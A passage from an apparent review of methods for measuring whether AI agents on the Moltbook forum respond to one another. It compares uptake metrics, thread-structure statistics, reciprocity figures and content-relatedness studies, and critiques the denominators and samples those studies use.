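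Zhu and colleagues warn that the score shows what tends to follow what, but does not establish that the trigger caused the response. Chance alone can produce high values. If 30 per cent of messages give reasons, independently of one another, at least one of any three messages will give reasons about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). Windows may also overlap, so one message can count as the response to several triggers. On a busy forum, the method is also likely to miss real responses, because ten unrelated comments may arrive between a question and its answer. Anyone using this method on Moltbook would do better to follow the reply links where they exist.

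### Uptake as resemblance

Studies of uptake ask whether a comment makes use of what it responds to. The cheapest evidence is shared vocabulary. Shekkizhar and Earle remove common words such as "the" from a post p and a comment c, and compute what is known as the Jaccard similarity:

J(c, p) = distinct words in both ÷ distinct words in either

Any two texts may share a few words by accident, so they also compare the comment with ten randomly chosen posts and subtract the average. The result is the comment's specificity:

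specificity = J(comment, its own post) − average J(comment, ten random posts)

A positive value means the comment resembles its own post more than it resembles other posts. A value near zero means the comment would have fitted other posts just as well.

The post "Backup script stopped after update" has four content words. The comment "Backup matters. Update often." also has four and shares two of them, so J is 2/6, or 0.33. The comment "Check file permissions" shares none, so J is 0 and its specificity after subtraction is zero or slightly negative, even though it might fix the script and the first comment is a platitude.

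To catch such cases, Shekkizhar and Earle repeat the calculation with embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, here 1,536, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. File permissions and backup scripts turn up in the same sort of text, so the useful comment should now score above zero. The two versions of specificity correlate only moderately, at 0.63 across about 50,000 pairs of posts and comments.

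Both versions depend on which random posts are used for comparison. Shekkizhar and Earle say only that the posts were randomly sampled. If they come from the whole site, a vague remark about consciousness under a philosophy post will look specific, because most of the random posts will be about something else. Random posts from the same submolt would be a stricter comparison and would help separate a response to the post from a comment that merely suits the community.

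Similarity to the post does not measure how a comment relates to the other comments, so Shekkizhar and Earle also compute information gain, the share of a comment's words or two-word phrases that have not appeared in the thread's earlier comments. Low gain can reveal that twenty agents are making the same point. But the pool of used words grows with every comment, so gain will tend to fall even in a good discussion. An irrelevant comment can also score high. Information gain is therefore best treated as a measure of redundancy rather than of uptake.

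### Uptake as dependence

Education researchers have measured uptake more directly. Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, collected 2,246 exchanges from American primary-school mathematics lessons, each made up of a pupil's remark and the teacher's next one. Three experts rated every exchange as low, mid or high in uptake. In one high-uptake exchange, a pupil explained that 70 minus 10 is 60, and the teacher asked "Why did we take away 10?" In a low-uptake one, a pupil said "Because the base of it is a hexagon", and the teacher called on somebody else.

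The researchers reasoned that if a teacher has taken up a pupil's remark, the reply should depend on it, and an informed reader should be able to pick out the real reply from replies taken at random from elsewhere. They trained a classifier, built on the language model BERT, to do this. It receives a remark s and a possible reply t, and estimates the probability P(t) that t is the real one. The score is

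uptake(s, t) = log 2 + ½ [ log P(t) + average of log(1 − P(t′)) ]

where t′ stands for the random replies. If the classifier can't tell real from random it gives every reply a probability of ½, and the score is 0. If it is completely certain and right, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. With 0.9 for the real reply and 0.1 for every random one, the score is about 0.59. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of the ½, which would turn the scale upside down. The plus sign follows from the standard definition of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the statistical distance on which the measure rests.) In practice Demszky and colleagues simply use P(t), which rises and falls with the score.

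The measure's rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.540, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A much cruder measure, the share of the pupil's words that the teacher repeated, reached 0.523. Measures that compared whole sentences by embedding did worse, at 0.39 to 0.45. The experts agreed with one another only about as closely as these measures agreed with them, so there was little room for any measure to do better. The classifier did better on answers and rephrasings that share few words with the original remark, but it still missed the rarer cases in which a teacher picks up the deeper sense of what a pupil said.

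Dependence best matches the idea that a reply's content should depend on the content of the earlier message. In principle it covers a reply such as "Check file permissions" and doesn't require agreement, politeness or repetition. But Demszky and colleagues trained the classifier on lessons, online tutoring and telephone calls, so its scores on agents' comments would mean little until someone had compared them with human ratings of such comments.

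As with specificity, the source of the random replies matters. When they come from other conversations, the classifier can often pick out the real reply by its topic. For a nested reply on a forum, a researcher could instead draw the random replies from elsewhere in the same thread. The classifier would then have to detect whether a reply answers that particular comment, which is the point at issue in the dispute over parallel monologue.

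### Uptake as a judgement about content

Other methods label the relation between two texts. An argument-relation classifier labels a pair of statements according to whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. Researchers can then report the share of replies that support or attack the comment above them. This measure comes closest to Pomerantz's work on agreement and disagreement, and it would separate a forum where members politely praise each other's posts from one where they argue. It is less suited to other kinds of exchange. If one agent asks which script has stopped and another answers "The nightly one", the answer neither supports nor attacks anything.

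People can also code stance by hand. Zhu and colleagues had annotators mark whether each message took a position on the chess puzzle and, if so, whether it was tentative. "I think 4 works because the king gets trapped" counts as tentative, while a bare "4" does not. The annotators never saw the board, so that they would judge the wording and not the chess. When a second annotator relabelled 12 of the 107 discussions, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 for stance and 0.72 for the function of a message. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the same guidelines, but its agreement with the human labels was only 0.52 for stance and 0.51 for function. Replacing trained annotators with a model would therefore make a study of millions of comments affordable, but the labels would be considerably less reliable.

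Stance in this sense is also a property of one message, because an agent can be tentative or certain without having read anyone else's messages. Stance becomes evidence of uptake only if a researcher follows it over time and finds, for instance, that an agent was certain, met an objection and then became tentative.

Researchers also use "uptake" for other quantities. Scheinberg and colleagues count the words and grammatical patterns that a language learner reuses after hearing them from a partner. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) uses a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how far a student follows a chatbot's lead, and converts the rating x into u = (3 − x)/2, which runs from +1 to −1. A student who rejects the chatbot's approach and demands another is rated 5, which converts to −1. The same objection would probably score high on Demszky and colleagues' measure, because it depends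 closely on what the chatbot had just written.

### Schegloff's objection

Schegloff (1993), in *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation*, questioned whether such numbers describe conversation at all. He examined the denominator of a rate, its numerator, and the domain from which the data come. For example, he criticized measuring sociability by laughs per minute. People laugh when something, such as a joke, has made laughter relevant. Someone who laughs three times in ten minutes has the same rate whether they heard three jokes or thirty, but they were a good audience only if they heard three. A defensible denominator would be the number of points at which laughter was relevant.

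The numerator raises a similar problem. People may show appreciation of a joke with a smile or a better joke instead of a laugh, and a laugh may be sarcastic. An analyst has to understand each case before counting it correctly, so counting saves little of the work it was meant to save. The domain matters too, because talk in a medical consultation or an interview follows its own rules, and a rate found there may not hold for ordinary conversation.

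Schegloff's first published study in the field dealt with some 500 instances, as he pointed out in the interview *On conversation analysis*, so he was not opposed to large collections. But he worried about what a total leaves out. In *Analyzing single episodes of interaction* (1987) he argued that social analysis must be able to explain single episodes. A percentage would have hidden the one police call in which the caller spoke first, yet that call led him to the idea of conditional relevance.

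Counting the new words a speaker picks up can give the opposite result from measuring them as a share of the new words on offer. In Scheinberg and colleagues' study, students picked up more new words from the AI than from a classmate, on average 11.2 against 8.6 when it was their first conversation and 4.6 against 2.6 when it was their second. But the AI also used more than twice as many words that were new to the student, and students picked up a smaller share of them, 9.3 per cent against 16.2 per cent from classmates. Once the researchers controlled for the number of new words on offer and for how much the student spoke, they found no reliable difference.

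### The reply from those who code

Many conversation analysts now use counts in their research. Stivers (2015), in *Coding social interaction*, concedes that any formal coding risks oversimplifying complex behaviour. She argues that this happens mostly when researchers design a coding scheme in advance and impose it on the talk. Conversation analysts can instead study a practice closely first, then derive their codes from how participants treat it. In *Finding codability*, Stivers and Rossi (2025) suggest limiting a phenomenon by its position and form before coding it. A researcher might, for example, count only what comes directly after a question that asks for information. Every case is then a place where an answer was due, which gives the kind of denominator Schegloff wanted.

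*Negotiating shared understanding* (Healey, Hough and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that coding repair gives up detail in order to generalise, but argues that it allows comparisons between groups, including ones that may help to detect Alzheimer's disease, and makes it possible to detect repair automatically. *Transforming interactional structures into codes* (Spiess, 2025) observes that the debate seems to be moving from whether conversation analysts should quantify to how they should do it.

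This reply works for careful coding by people who have studied the practice, but not automatically for measures that a program computes over everything in a database. Education research has used both better and worse denominators. Demszky and colleagues left out pupils' remarks of fewer than five words, reasoning that "yes" gives a teacher little to take up, and the software package *Edu-ConvoKit* (2024) applies their measure under the same restriction. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) reports uptake and other behaviour as hourly rates, so that long sessions don't score higher merely for being long. But a tutor can build on a learner's contribution only when the learner has made one, so an hour with a learner who says little offers few chances.

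The measures used or proposed for agent forums vary just as much:

| Measure | What it is counted over | Was a response due there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting rate, re-entry | All comments | No. Nothing obliges a commenter to answer another comment or to come back. |
| Maximum depth | Nothing, as it is a length | No. A question and its answer make a complete exchange at depth 1. |
| Reciprocity | Pairs with at least one reply | Sometimes. A question calls for a reply, but thanks usually don't. |
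| Eziz's q and π | Comments with enough time to get a reply | Sometimes, for the same reason. |
| Follow-up and repair rates | Detected challenges | Usually, if the challenged agent could see the challenge. |
| Trigger-and-response windows | Messages of one type | Yes after a request for reasons, doubtful after most other triggers. |
| Specificity | Comments and the posts above them | Partly. Readers expect a comment to bear on its post. |
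| Demszky and colleagues' measure | Replies to remarks of five words or more | Mostly, since the remark contains something to take up. |

Eziz's risk set doesn't answer Schegloff, because it ensures only that each comment had time to get a reply, not that the comment called for one. Most of the comments in it may have been statements that nobody needed to answer. A low π could therefore mean that agents ignore questions or that they hardly ask any.

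Specificity and the measure from Demszky and colleagues have a different weakness, which is in their numerators. Their denominators are tolerable, because a comment can fairly be expected to relate to its post. But shared words and recognisable topics are uncertain signs that the commenter used what the post said.

The objection applies least to the follow-up and repair rates, because a challenge calls for an answer. It would apply even less if the rates included only challenges to agents that later wrote elsewhere in the thread. Each such restriction makes a missing reply more meaningful but leaves fewer cases to count. Zhang and colleagues found 171 challenges among 1,520 nested comments in Moltbook's philosophy community, which is too few to restrict much further and still estimate a rate with any precision.

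## Do agents reply to one another or only to the first post?

Agents reply mostly to the first post. In five studies of Moltbook's first three weeks, only 4 to 13 per cent of comments replied to another comment, and the rest replied to the post. In later data, most long threads contain some nested replies, but the chains stay short.

### How flat the threads are

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed 115,031 comments from the site's first three and a half days. Nearly 95 per cent of posts received at least one comment, but 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. The 93 per cent from Chen and colleagues is a different measure, the share of comments that were top-level. The two figures are close because every nested reply answers a comment, so the average number of replies per comment equals the share of comments that are nested. In Holtz's data that average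 was 0.07, so about 93 per cent of comments were top-level.

The table lists the main structural results. Some of the percentages are calculated from counts in the papers. The last column gives reciprocity as a share of account pairs, though not every paper reports it this way.

| Study | Period (2026) | Comments | Nesting rate | Depth of threads | Pairs with replies both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
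| Holtz | 27–31 January | 115,031 | 7% | Deepest thread reaches 5 | 10.9% |
| Eziz | 28 January–4 February | 223,317 | 13% | 0.1% of threads reach depth 3 | 1.0% (within one thread) |
| Li and colleagues | Launch–4 February | About 500,000 | 4% | – | 6.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 27 January–16 February | 1.55 million | 7–8% | 16–22% of threads have a reply chain | – |
| Shekkizhar and Earle | 27 January–17 February | 3.53 million | 5% | – | – |
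| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 6.7 million | – | 0.5% of threads reach depth 3 | 1.7% |
| Garcia | 27 January–6 October | 19.6 million | – | Median maximum depth is 3 in threads of 25–99 comments | – |

The studies by Eziz and by Li and colleagues cover almost the same week, yet their nesting rates differ by a factor of three. They used different crawls of the site, which probably captured different comments. Shekkizhar and Earle found a nesting rate of 5 per cent in each of three datasets, but these aren't independent checks because the datasets overlap. Together they hold about 5.6 million comments, of which only 3.5 million are distinct.

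Chen and colleagues also followed threads over time, and report that the share of posts with a reply chain involving several authors fell from 26.7 per cent in the period to 6 February to 7.0 per cent after 9 February. (The first figure must have an unusual base, because they also report that only 21.8 per cent of posts in that period had any reply chain.) The drop need not mean that agents were losing interest in each other, because the average number of comments per post also fell, from 31.7 to 1.7, and a thread with one or two comments has little room for a chain. The nesting rate rose slightly, from 7.0 to 8.2 per cent, so agents that still commented were about as likely as before to answer a comment, although the self-reply rate also rose, from 6.2 to 13.6 per cent.

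Thread size also affects the best-known figure from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found that 85.6 per cent of 519,297 commented threads were flat, meaning that no comment in them had a reply. The median thread had only two commenters. If every comment after the first had a 5 per cent chance of being a nested reply, 95 per cent of threads with two comments would be flat, but only 29 per cent of threads with 25 comments. A high share of flat threads may partly reflect how few comments most posts get.

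### Authors who don't come back

In 91.4 per cent of the commented threads Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, the original poster never commented. This is stronger evidence against conversation than a flat thread structure is, because comments are usually addressed to the original poster. However, many comments don't call for an answer, and for most of the period studied, the platform's checklist had no step for reading replies.

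In 39.5 per cent of these threads, one agent other than the post's author wrote more than half of the comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues call such threads "parasitic", but their definition also fits any thread whose only comment came from another agent. Their count of cases in which one agent wrote at least five comments under a post is more informative. That agent was the post's author in 4,954 cases and another agent in 58,747.

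In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) collected 17.7 million comments up to the end of July. Of the 183,565 accounts that had written anything, about 138,000, or three-quarters, had posted but never commented, so they had never answered anyone in public.

### Replies within seconds or not at all

Eziz measured how long comments took to get their first direct reply. 9.42 per cent of comments had one within five minutes, and 9.82 per cent within an hour. Half of all the replies came within 4.55 seconds and 88 per cent within 30 seconds. The median thread lasted less than two and a half minutes.

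One explanation is that agents answer what they see during a visit and rarely return. At the time, the platform's routine called for visits at least four hours apart. If many agents had used their next visit to answer comments, a second wave of replies should have appeared some hours later. Nearly all the comments in Eziz's dataset come from a continuous 63.5-hour stretch in early February, long enough to show such a wave, but very few late replies arrived.

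Eziz lists limited memory and rapid switching between tasks as possible reasons, along with causes outside the agents. The site may have stopped showing older comments, moderation may have slowed some replies, or software may have sent comments in batches, in which case a script could post a comment and its answer in a single run. The formula for reply times does not exclude accounts that reply to themselves, so some of the fastest replies may be one program continuing its own text.

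In Eziz's supplementary results, 11 per cent of comments in the general and social submolts got a reply, after a median wait of 4.5 seconds. These submolts held 85 per cent of the comments. In technical submolts only 1.7 per cent got a reply, after a median of 104 seconds, and philosophy submolts were nearly the same. Replies were rare everywhere, but a group of automated responders in the general submolts would explain why the waits of a few seconds were mainly there. If so, they raised the overall reply rate, and replies on most of the site were even rarer than the overall figure of 9.4 per cent suggests.

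Comments posted before a 41.7-hour gap in the archive are weak evidence that the fast responders arrived later. Only 1.05 per cent of those comments got a reply, and the median reply took more than eight minutes. But this earlier stretch lasted under three hours and contained just 30 replies.

Eziz also looked for a four-hour rhythm in the comments and found almost none. The score was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (comments spread evenly over the four-hour cycle) to 1 (all comments at the same point in the cycle). Agents may still have been running on timers, since timers that start at different moments will not produce a common rhythm.

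The first comment on a post also tends to come quickly. Holtz found a median wait of 24 seconds, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 55 seconds over their longer period. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that automated responders were involved and that such times are incompatible with reading and writing. Automated responders are a plausible explanation, but they acknowledge elsewhere that a language model could read a post and compose a reply within seconds. The speed rules out a person typing the reply, but an agent could still have used the post's content.

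### Why the reciprocity figures differ

Published reciprocity figures range from 1.0 per cent (Eziz) to 19.7 per cent (Holtz), with 3.3 per cent (Zerhoudi and colleagues) and 12.9 per cent (Li and colleagues) in between. Much of this twentyfold range arises because the researchers counted different things.

One difference is the denominator. Holtz counts directed ties (A to B and B to A are two), whereas Eziz counts pairs. If r is the share of directed ties that are returned, the share of pairs is

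p = r ÷ (2 − r)

Measured as a share of pairs instead of directed ties, Holtz's reciprocity figure falls from 19.7 to 10.9 per cent, and Zerhoudi and colleagues' falls from 3.3 to 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues don't state their formula, but they used NetworkX, which counts directed ties. On that basis, their figure falls from 12.9 to 6.9 per cent.

The studies also built different networks. Eziz counts a pair only if both replies occurred in the same thread, while Holtz uses a site-wide network. If A comments on B's post about backups on Monday and B comments on A's post about poetry on Thursday, Holtz would count a mutual tie even if neither agent had read the other's comment. Eziz's measure is therefore closer to an exchange in the ordinary sense, and it gives the lowest figure.

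The remaining difference is the length of the observation period. On Moltbook, site-wide reciprocity fell as the windows grew, even though a longer window should raise it by giving agents more time to return a comment. Holtz's network had about 6,000 accounts, so two active agents had a fair chance of meeting twice. Zerhoudi and colleagues observed more than 120,000 accounts, most of which did not stay. Of those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7 per cent had gone quiet more than two days before the data ended. Each of these accounts could leave one-way ties that it would never return.

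A few very active accounts make all of these figures harder to interpret. In Holtz's network, the average agent had replied to 11.7 others, but the median agent had replied to only one. An account that comments under nearly everyone's posts will have a mutual tie with anyone who comments on its posts.

Di Ciocco and colleagues studied groups of three accounts instead of pairs, comparing Moltbook with Reddit in 2008. On Moltbook, a larger share of the groups consisted of one account commenting on two unconnected others, neither of which responded. Groups with replies in both directions were rarer than on Reddit. They call Moltbook's behaviour "broadcast-like", which fits the other evidence. But the number of these one-way groups grows very quickly with one account's activity. An account that comments on 1,000 unconnected authors and gets no replies creates 499,500 of them. The result may therefore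 describe a few heavy commenters better than it describes a typical agent.

### What the human-like patterns leave open

Other studies have found that Moltbook looks much like a human forum. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Garcia and his co-authors report that comments are concentrated on a few posts, a pattern known as a heavy tail, and that interest in a post fades much as it does on human forums. A ten-hour-old post gains comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. One clear difference is that when the number of comments doubles, upvotes rise by only about 73 per cent, whereas on Reddit they roughly double.

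A heavy tail in comments per post and a decline in comments as a post ages can both arise without agents responding to one another. Every agent could pick a post from the top of the feed, write a top-level comment without loading the others, and leave. If comments help keep a post near the top, busy posts would get busier, which would produce the heavy tail. Comments on a post would then decline as newer posts pushed it down the feed.

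Garcia finds that the number of top-level comments grows in proportion to the total number of comments, as on Reddit, and takes this as a sign that agents thread their conversations much as people do. But proportional growth shows only that the share of comments replying to other comments stays about the same in small and large threads. Growth would be exactly proportional even on a forum with no nested replies, where every comment is top-level.

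Second, deeper threads tend to be narrower for their size, where width is the largest number of comments at any one depth. Human discussions show almost the same relationship. Garcia and his co-authors point out a simpler cause, which is that depth on Moltbook hardly changes with size, so extra comments have to add width. By their estimates, a thread with four times as many comments is about 4.6 times as wide but only 15 per cent deeper.

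Short paths are not good evidence of exchange either. A path is a chain of ties between two accounts, and its length is the number of ties in it. The average shortest path was 2.91 in Holtz's network and 2.39 in Li and colleagues' network. Both studies also found high local clustering, meaning that accounts tied to the same agent are often tied to each other. Networks with short paths and high clustering are called small-world networks. Li and colleagues suggest that Moltbook's structure reflects social dynamics like those of human communities, although they also note that there is little back-and-forth. Holtz cautions that networks with no social content can have the same structure.

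For example, two advertising bots could each paste a comment under posts by the same 1,000 authors, and one bot could also comment on a post by the other, without anyone replying to anything.

- Any two authors are two steps apart, because both are tied to the same bots. The average path length is about 2.
- Each author has two neighbours, the bots, and these are tied to each other. Average local clustering is therefore almost 1, its maximum.
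- Reciprocity is zero.

This network is more "small-world" than Moltbook, yet it contains no exchange. Holtz's clustering figures suggest that something similar may be happening on Moltbook. Average local clustering there was 0.470, but global clustering, the share of all connected triples of accounts that form closed triangles, was only 0.043. Such a gap would be expected when a few hubs connect many accounts that have nothing to do with each other. In the example network, global clustering is 0.003.

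### After March 2026

Most of the thread statistics describe the site's first six weeks, before or just after the checklist began telling agents to read replies to their own posts. Garcia's data run to 6 October and are the best evidence for the later period, although they combine it with the earlier weeks and miss some comments. The thread analysis covers discussions of 25 to 99 comments and excludes posts that bots had flooded. In only 13.2 per cent of these discussions did every comment reply directly to the first post.

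Thread size alone could explain why that seems so different from the earlier 85.6 per cent. If each comment after the first had a 5 per cent chance of being nested, about 13.5 per cent of threads with 40 comments would be flat.

The median maximum depth of 3 is harder to explain this way. To reach depth 3, a thread needs a reply to a reply. At a nesting rate of 5 per cent, a thread of 40 comments would contain about two nested replies, and both would have to fall in the same chain. For half the threads to get that deep, either nesting must be more common in these discussions than the early studies found, or nested replies must tend to follow one another. Either would mean somewhat more back-and-forth than the early figures imply. Garcia and his co-authors also note that maximum depth clustered around a single value at launch but had two peaks in the longer data, so the shape of threads did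 change.

The new checklist step could be responsible. Di Ciocco and colleagues print a sample record from a thread of 9 August in which a post's author answers a comment with a reply that begins "Exactly". One reply among more than 2,000 comments cannot establish a trend. Neither study reports nesting rates or author absence by month, so the size of any change after March is unknown. Both teams have published their data, however, and the monthly figures would be simple to calculate.

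## Do comments take up what they are posted under?

Many Moltbook comments don't take up the post they appear under. Most sit directly under a post and could still be good answers to it, so researchers have compared their content with that of the posts. Depending on the test, between about a quarter and 60 per cent of comments in the site's first weeks had some detectable connection to their post. Replies to other comments showed a connection more often. Agents' later posts show little sign of having changed in response to the comments they received.

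### Words in common

An agent that pastes the same text everywhere can't be responding to what it reads, so Shekkizhar and Earle began by checking how much agents vary their comments. They compressed pairs of comments by the same agent and measured how much the second comment added to the compressed size. Identical comments score near 0 and unrelated ones near 1. Among agents with at least ten comments, 67.5 per cent averaged 0.8 or more, and only 3.6 per cent averaged less than 0.5.

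This result is less secure than it looks, because Shekkizhar and Earle reject the same compression measure when they compare comments with posts. It gives nearly identical values for texts as short as a typical comment (22 words or word pieces), and an agent's own comments are just as short. An agent could also vary its comments while ignoring everyone else. Under a complaint that most roadmaps are only mood boards, one agent wrote "As botcrong, I find myself contemplating the nature of digital existence." It could write a new reflection like this every time without reading any posts.

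Shekkizhar and Earle then calculated the specificity of about 50,000 comments, which is how much more each comment resembles its own post than random posts. They report that 65 per cent of the comments had no distinguishing vocabulary in common with their post. This includes about 56 per cent that shared no content words with it. The other 9 per cent presumably shared a few, but no more than with random posts.

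Shekkizhar and Earle repeated the test with embeddings, which can detect similar meaning in different words. Of the comments that shared no words with their post, 29 per cent were related to it in meaning. They take this as confirmation, since the other 71 per cent were generic on both tests. But it also means that the word count had missed a connection in about 16 per cent of all comments (29 per cent of the 56 per cent that shared no words). Subtracting these leaves between 40 and 49 per cent of comments with no connection to their post on either test, depending on how the uncertain 9 per cent would have scored. That is well below the headline figure of 65 per cent, though the tests are easy to pass. A vague remark about money under a post about payments would probably count as connected.

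### What each further comment adds

Even relevant comments may all make the same point. For 20,000 posts with at least five comments, Shekkizhar and Earle calculated how much of each comment was new compared with all the comments before it.

| Position of the comment | New words | New two-word phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 82% | 92% |
| 5th | 63% | 84% |
| 10th | 45% | 69% |
| 15th | 32% | 54% |
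| 20th | 21% | 37% |
| 30th | 10% | 18% |

They conclude that by the 15th comment, about two-thirds of what a commenter writes has already been said. This overstates the redundancy, because any long thread leaves fewer unused words for later comments, and more than half of the two-word phrases at the 15th comment were still new.

The bottom rows also describe unusual threads, since about 95 per cent of posts had 24 or fewer comments and so never reached a 30th. When an agent commented on a post, it did so more than once in roughly a fifth of cases, and accounts are most likely to paste the same text repeatedly in long threads. The steep fall after the 15th comment may therefore come as much from a few accounts repeating themselves as from different agents making the same point. Counting only each agent's first comment in a thread would separate these two causes.

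### A language model as judge

Shekkizhar and Earle also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify 2,000 comments, each shown with its post. It classed 28 per cent as spam, 22 per cent as off-topic and 17 per cent as self-promotion. It classed only 13 per cent as substantive and 12 per cent as on topic, and the rest as generic praise. On a scale from 1 to 5, the comments averaged 1.85 for how specifically they addressed the post.

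These percentages describe the paper's sample, not Moltbook as a whole, although the abstract gives them without that warning. The sample consisted of 500 comments with high specificity, 1,000 with zero and 500 with negative specificity. Three-quarters of the sampled comments were therefore no closer to their own post than to others, compared with 65 per cent of comments on the site. If the 500 high-scoring comments were typical of all comments with positive specificity, correcting for this would raise the share that was substantive or on topic only from 25 to about 30 per cent.

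The differences within the sample are more useful. The model classified 62 per cent of the high-specificity comments as substantive or on topic. It scored them 3.29 on average for addressing the post, compared with 1.38 for comments with zero specificity. So a crude count of shared words picks out comments that a reader would probably call relevant.

However, the reader here was another language model. Shekkizhar and Earle call its categories a "ground-truth taxonomy", but checked them only against a second Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 of the pairs. The two models agreed on 66.5 per cent of these, a kappa of 0.557, which is usually considered moderate agreement. Models from the same company may also make the same mistakes, and human ratings of even a few hundred comments would have been a better check.

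### Replies to other comments

The few comments that reply to another comment have much more word overlap with it than top-level comments have with their post. In Shekkizhar and Earle's data, the average overlap was 0.095 for nested replies and 0.024 for top-level comments.

Much of this fourfold difference could come from length alone. A long post lowers the score because all its distinct words count in the denominator. If a comment of ten distinct words shares two of them with another comment of ten distinct words, the overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. If it shares two with a post of 60 distinct words, the overlap is 2/68, or 0.03.

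Shekkizhar and Earle also found that only 27 per cent of nested replies shared no words with their target, compared with 56 per cent of top-level comments. Length can't explain this difference as easily. A short comment offers fewer words to share than a long post does, so length should have pushed the difference the other way. They caution, though, that the agents that write nested replies may be more sophisticated. If so, the difference may arise because better commenters use the reply function, not because using it improves their comments.

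*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to find a similar pattern in 2.8 million comments from the 100 largest submolts. Top-level comments had an average similarity of 0.230 to their post. Comments at depths 2 and 3 had similarities of 0.477 and 0.433 to the comment they answered. The paper describes the threads as "locally responsive but globally drifting".

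"Locally responsive" fits these numbers, but "globally drifting" is harder to defend. Similarity to the original post rose with depth, from 0.230 to 0.288 to 0.335. Dube and colleagues attribute the rise to survivorship, meaning that threads that stay on topic are more likely to grow deep. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence of drift. Local similarity fell only slightly between depths 2 and 3, and fewer than 2,000 comments were at depth 3.

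Two agents may also use similar language without either responding to the other. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) examined this in reference games, in which players must agree on which abstract shape they are describing. It compared real partners with artificial pairs of players from different games. Human partners shared far more expressions than the artificial pairs did, but the difference was small for agents because models with similar training tend to describe the same shape in similar words anyway. Comparing nested replies on Moltbook with other comments in the same thread would show how much of their similarity comes from the topic or the model.

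### Support, restatement and disagreement

Zerhoudi and colleagues asked what comments do with the text they respond to. They used a classifier trained on human debates and social media conversations to label the relation between each pair of texts:

| Relation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| No argumentative relation | 64.55% |
| One supports the other | 34.18% |
| One rephrases the other | 1.26% |
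| The two conflict | 0.01% |

They interpret the top row as meaning that most comments are unrelated in content to what came before. The classifier can't establish that, since a comment can respond without arguing. The row is better read as an upper limit on how many comments ignored what they were posted under.

The figure for conflict implies one disagreement in 10,000 pairs, which is hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues searched for a short list of phrases and found challenges in 11 per cent of nested comments in Moltbook's philosophy community. Their definition of a challenge is broader, and challenges are likely in philosophy, but that hardly explains a thousandfold gap. The classifier probably misses a lot of disagreement between agents, and Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well it works on agents' writing.

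They also compared about 319,000 pairs of a post and its first comment with about 320,000 pairs of a first and second comment in a chain. Both rephrasing and pairs with no argumentative relation were more common further down the chain. This can fit with the finding that nested replies are closer to their targets, because the measures can disagree about the same reply even when both work as intended. A reply that restates its target scores high on shared words but adds nothing to the argument. A reply that says thanks or supplies a requested detail can be responsive and still count as "no relation".

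Zerhoudi and colleagues report the average word overlap between top-level comments and their posts as 0.69 per cent in one place and 3.2 per cent in another. They describe both as the single-word version of the overlap score above and don't explain the difference. Shekkizhar and Earle's equivalent is 2.4 per cent, which makes the higher figure more plausible. Neither figure supports the claim that comments share "essentially no vocabulary" with posts, because a comment of ten distinct words under a post of 80 scores only 3.4 per cent if three of its words come from the post, and only 12.5 per cent if all ten do.

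Another analysis in the same paper found more of a connection between comments and posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments into nine broad topics, such as technology, identity and promotion. Weighted by topic size, about 54 per cent of comments had the same topic as their post, compared with about 18 per cent expected from random pairing. Filtering left less than a third of their comments in this analysis and may have removed many of the least relevant ones. Matching a post's broad topic also requires much less than responding to what the post says. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that comments are unrelated to their posts.

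### Formulaic comments and apparent learning

Dube and colleagues report that 62.3 per cent of comments were "low-substantive", against 4.7 per cent of posts. The term covers social pleasantries, promotion, and predictable continuations that nominally address a post but add nothing to it. The comment figure combines the 47.9 per cent that their detection method identified as low-substantive with another 14.4 per cent that they added because those comments had no assigned topic. A comment without a topic may be short or unusual rather than low-substantive. Dube and colleagues say they have not checked the detection against human judgement.

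A formulaic comment can also be an appropriate response. "Welcome!" contains no new information, but most people would expect it under an introduction.

The most favourable account is *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), by Chen, Guan and colleagues, the team that coined "parallel monologue". Two people classified 138 comments by hand and agreed well (kappa = 0.78). They labelled 22 per cent as validation ("This analogy is gold"), 18 per cent as extensions of the post's idea, 12 per cent as applications and 8 per cent as questions. Only 19 per cent were spam. In one example of an extension, a post described smart contracts as databases with permissions, and an agent applied the same model to the external services its own systems use.

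Sampling probably explains most of the conflict with the larger studies. Chen and colleagues removed automated spam posts from their data, then chose five threads, including two skill tutorials with more than 1,000 comments each. They read only the first 25 to 30 comments in each, before commenters had much chance to repeat each other. Their percentages describe the opening of a few popular discussions and are weak evidence about the site as a whole.

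The two studies may also be drawing different conclusions from similar comments because their methods differ. Chen and colleagues would count "This analogy is gold" as validation, a recognised step in learning from peers. Shekkizhar and Earle's judge might well have classed it as generic praise, even though it fits only a post that contains an analogy.

Chen and colleagues caution that these comments resemble peer learning but do not show that any agent learned. One agent wrote that it was saving a post to its "local learnings", but we can't tell from the comment whether it did or whether it ever used what it saved. Dube and colleagues examined the files and settings of one representative OpenClaw agent and found that posts it read during a visit were not automatically stored in memory. They argue that most apparent learning is better explained by the text in the agent's context at the time.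 An agent can still choose to save an observation, so their argument makes lasting uptake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Do agents' later posts change?

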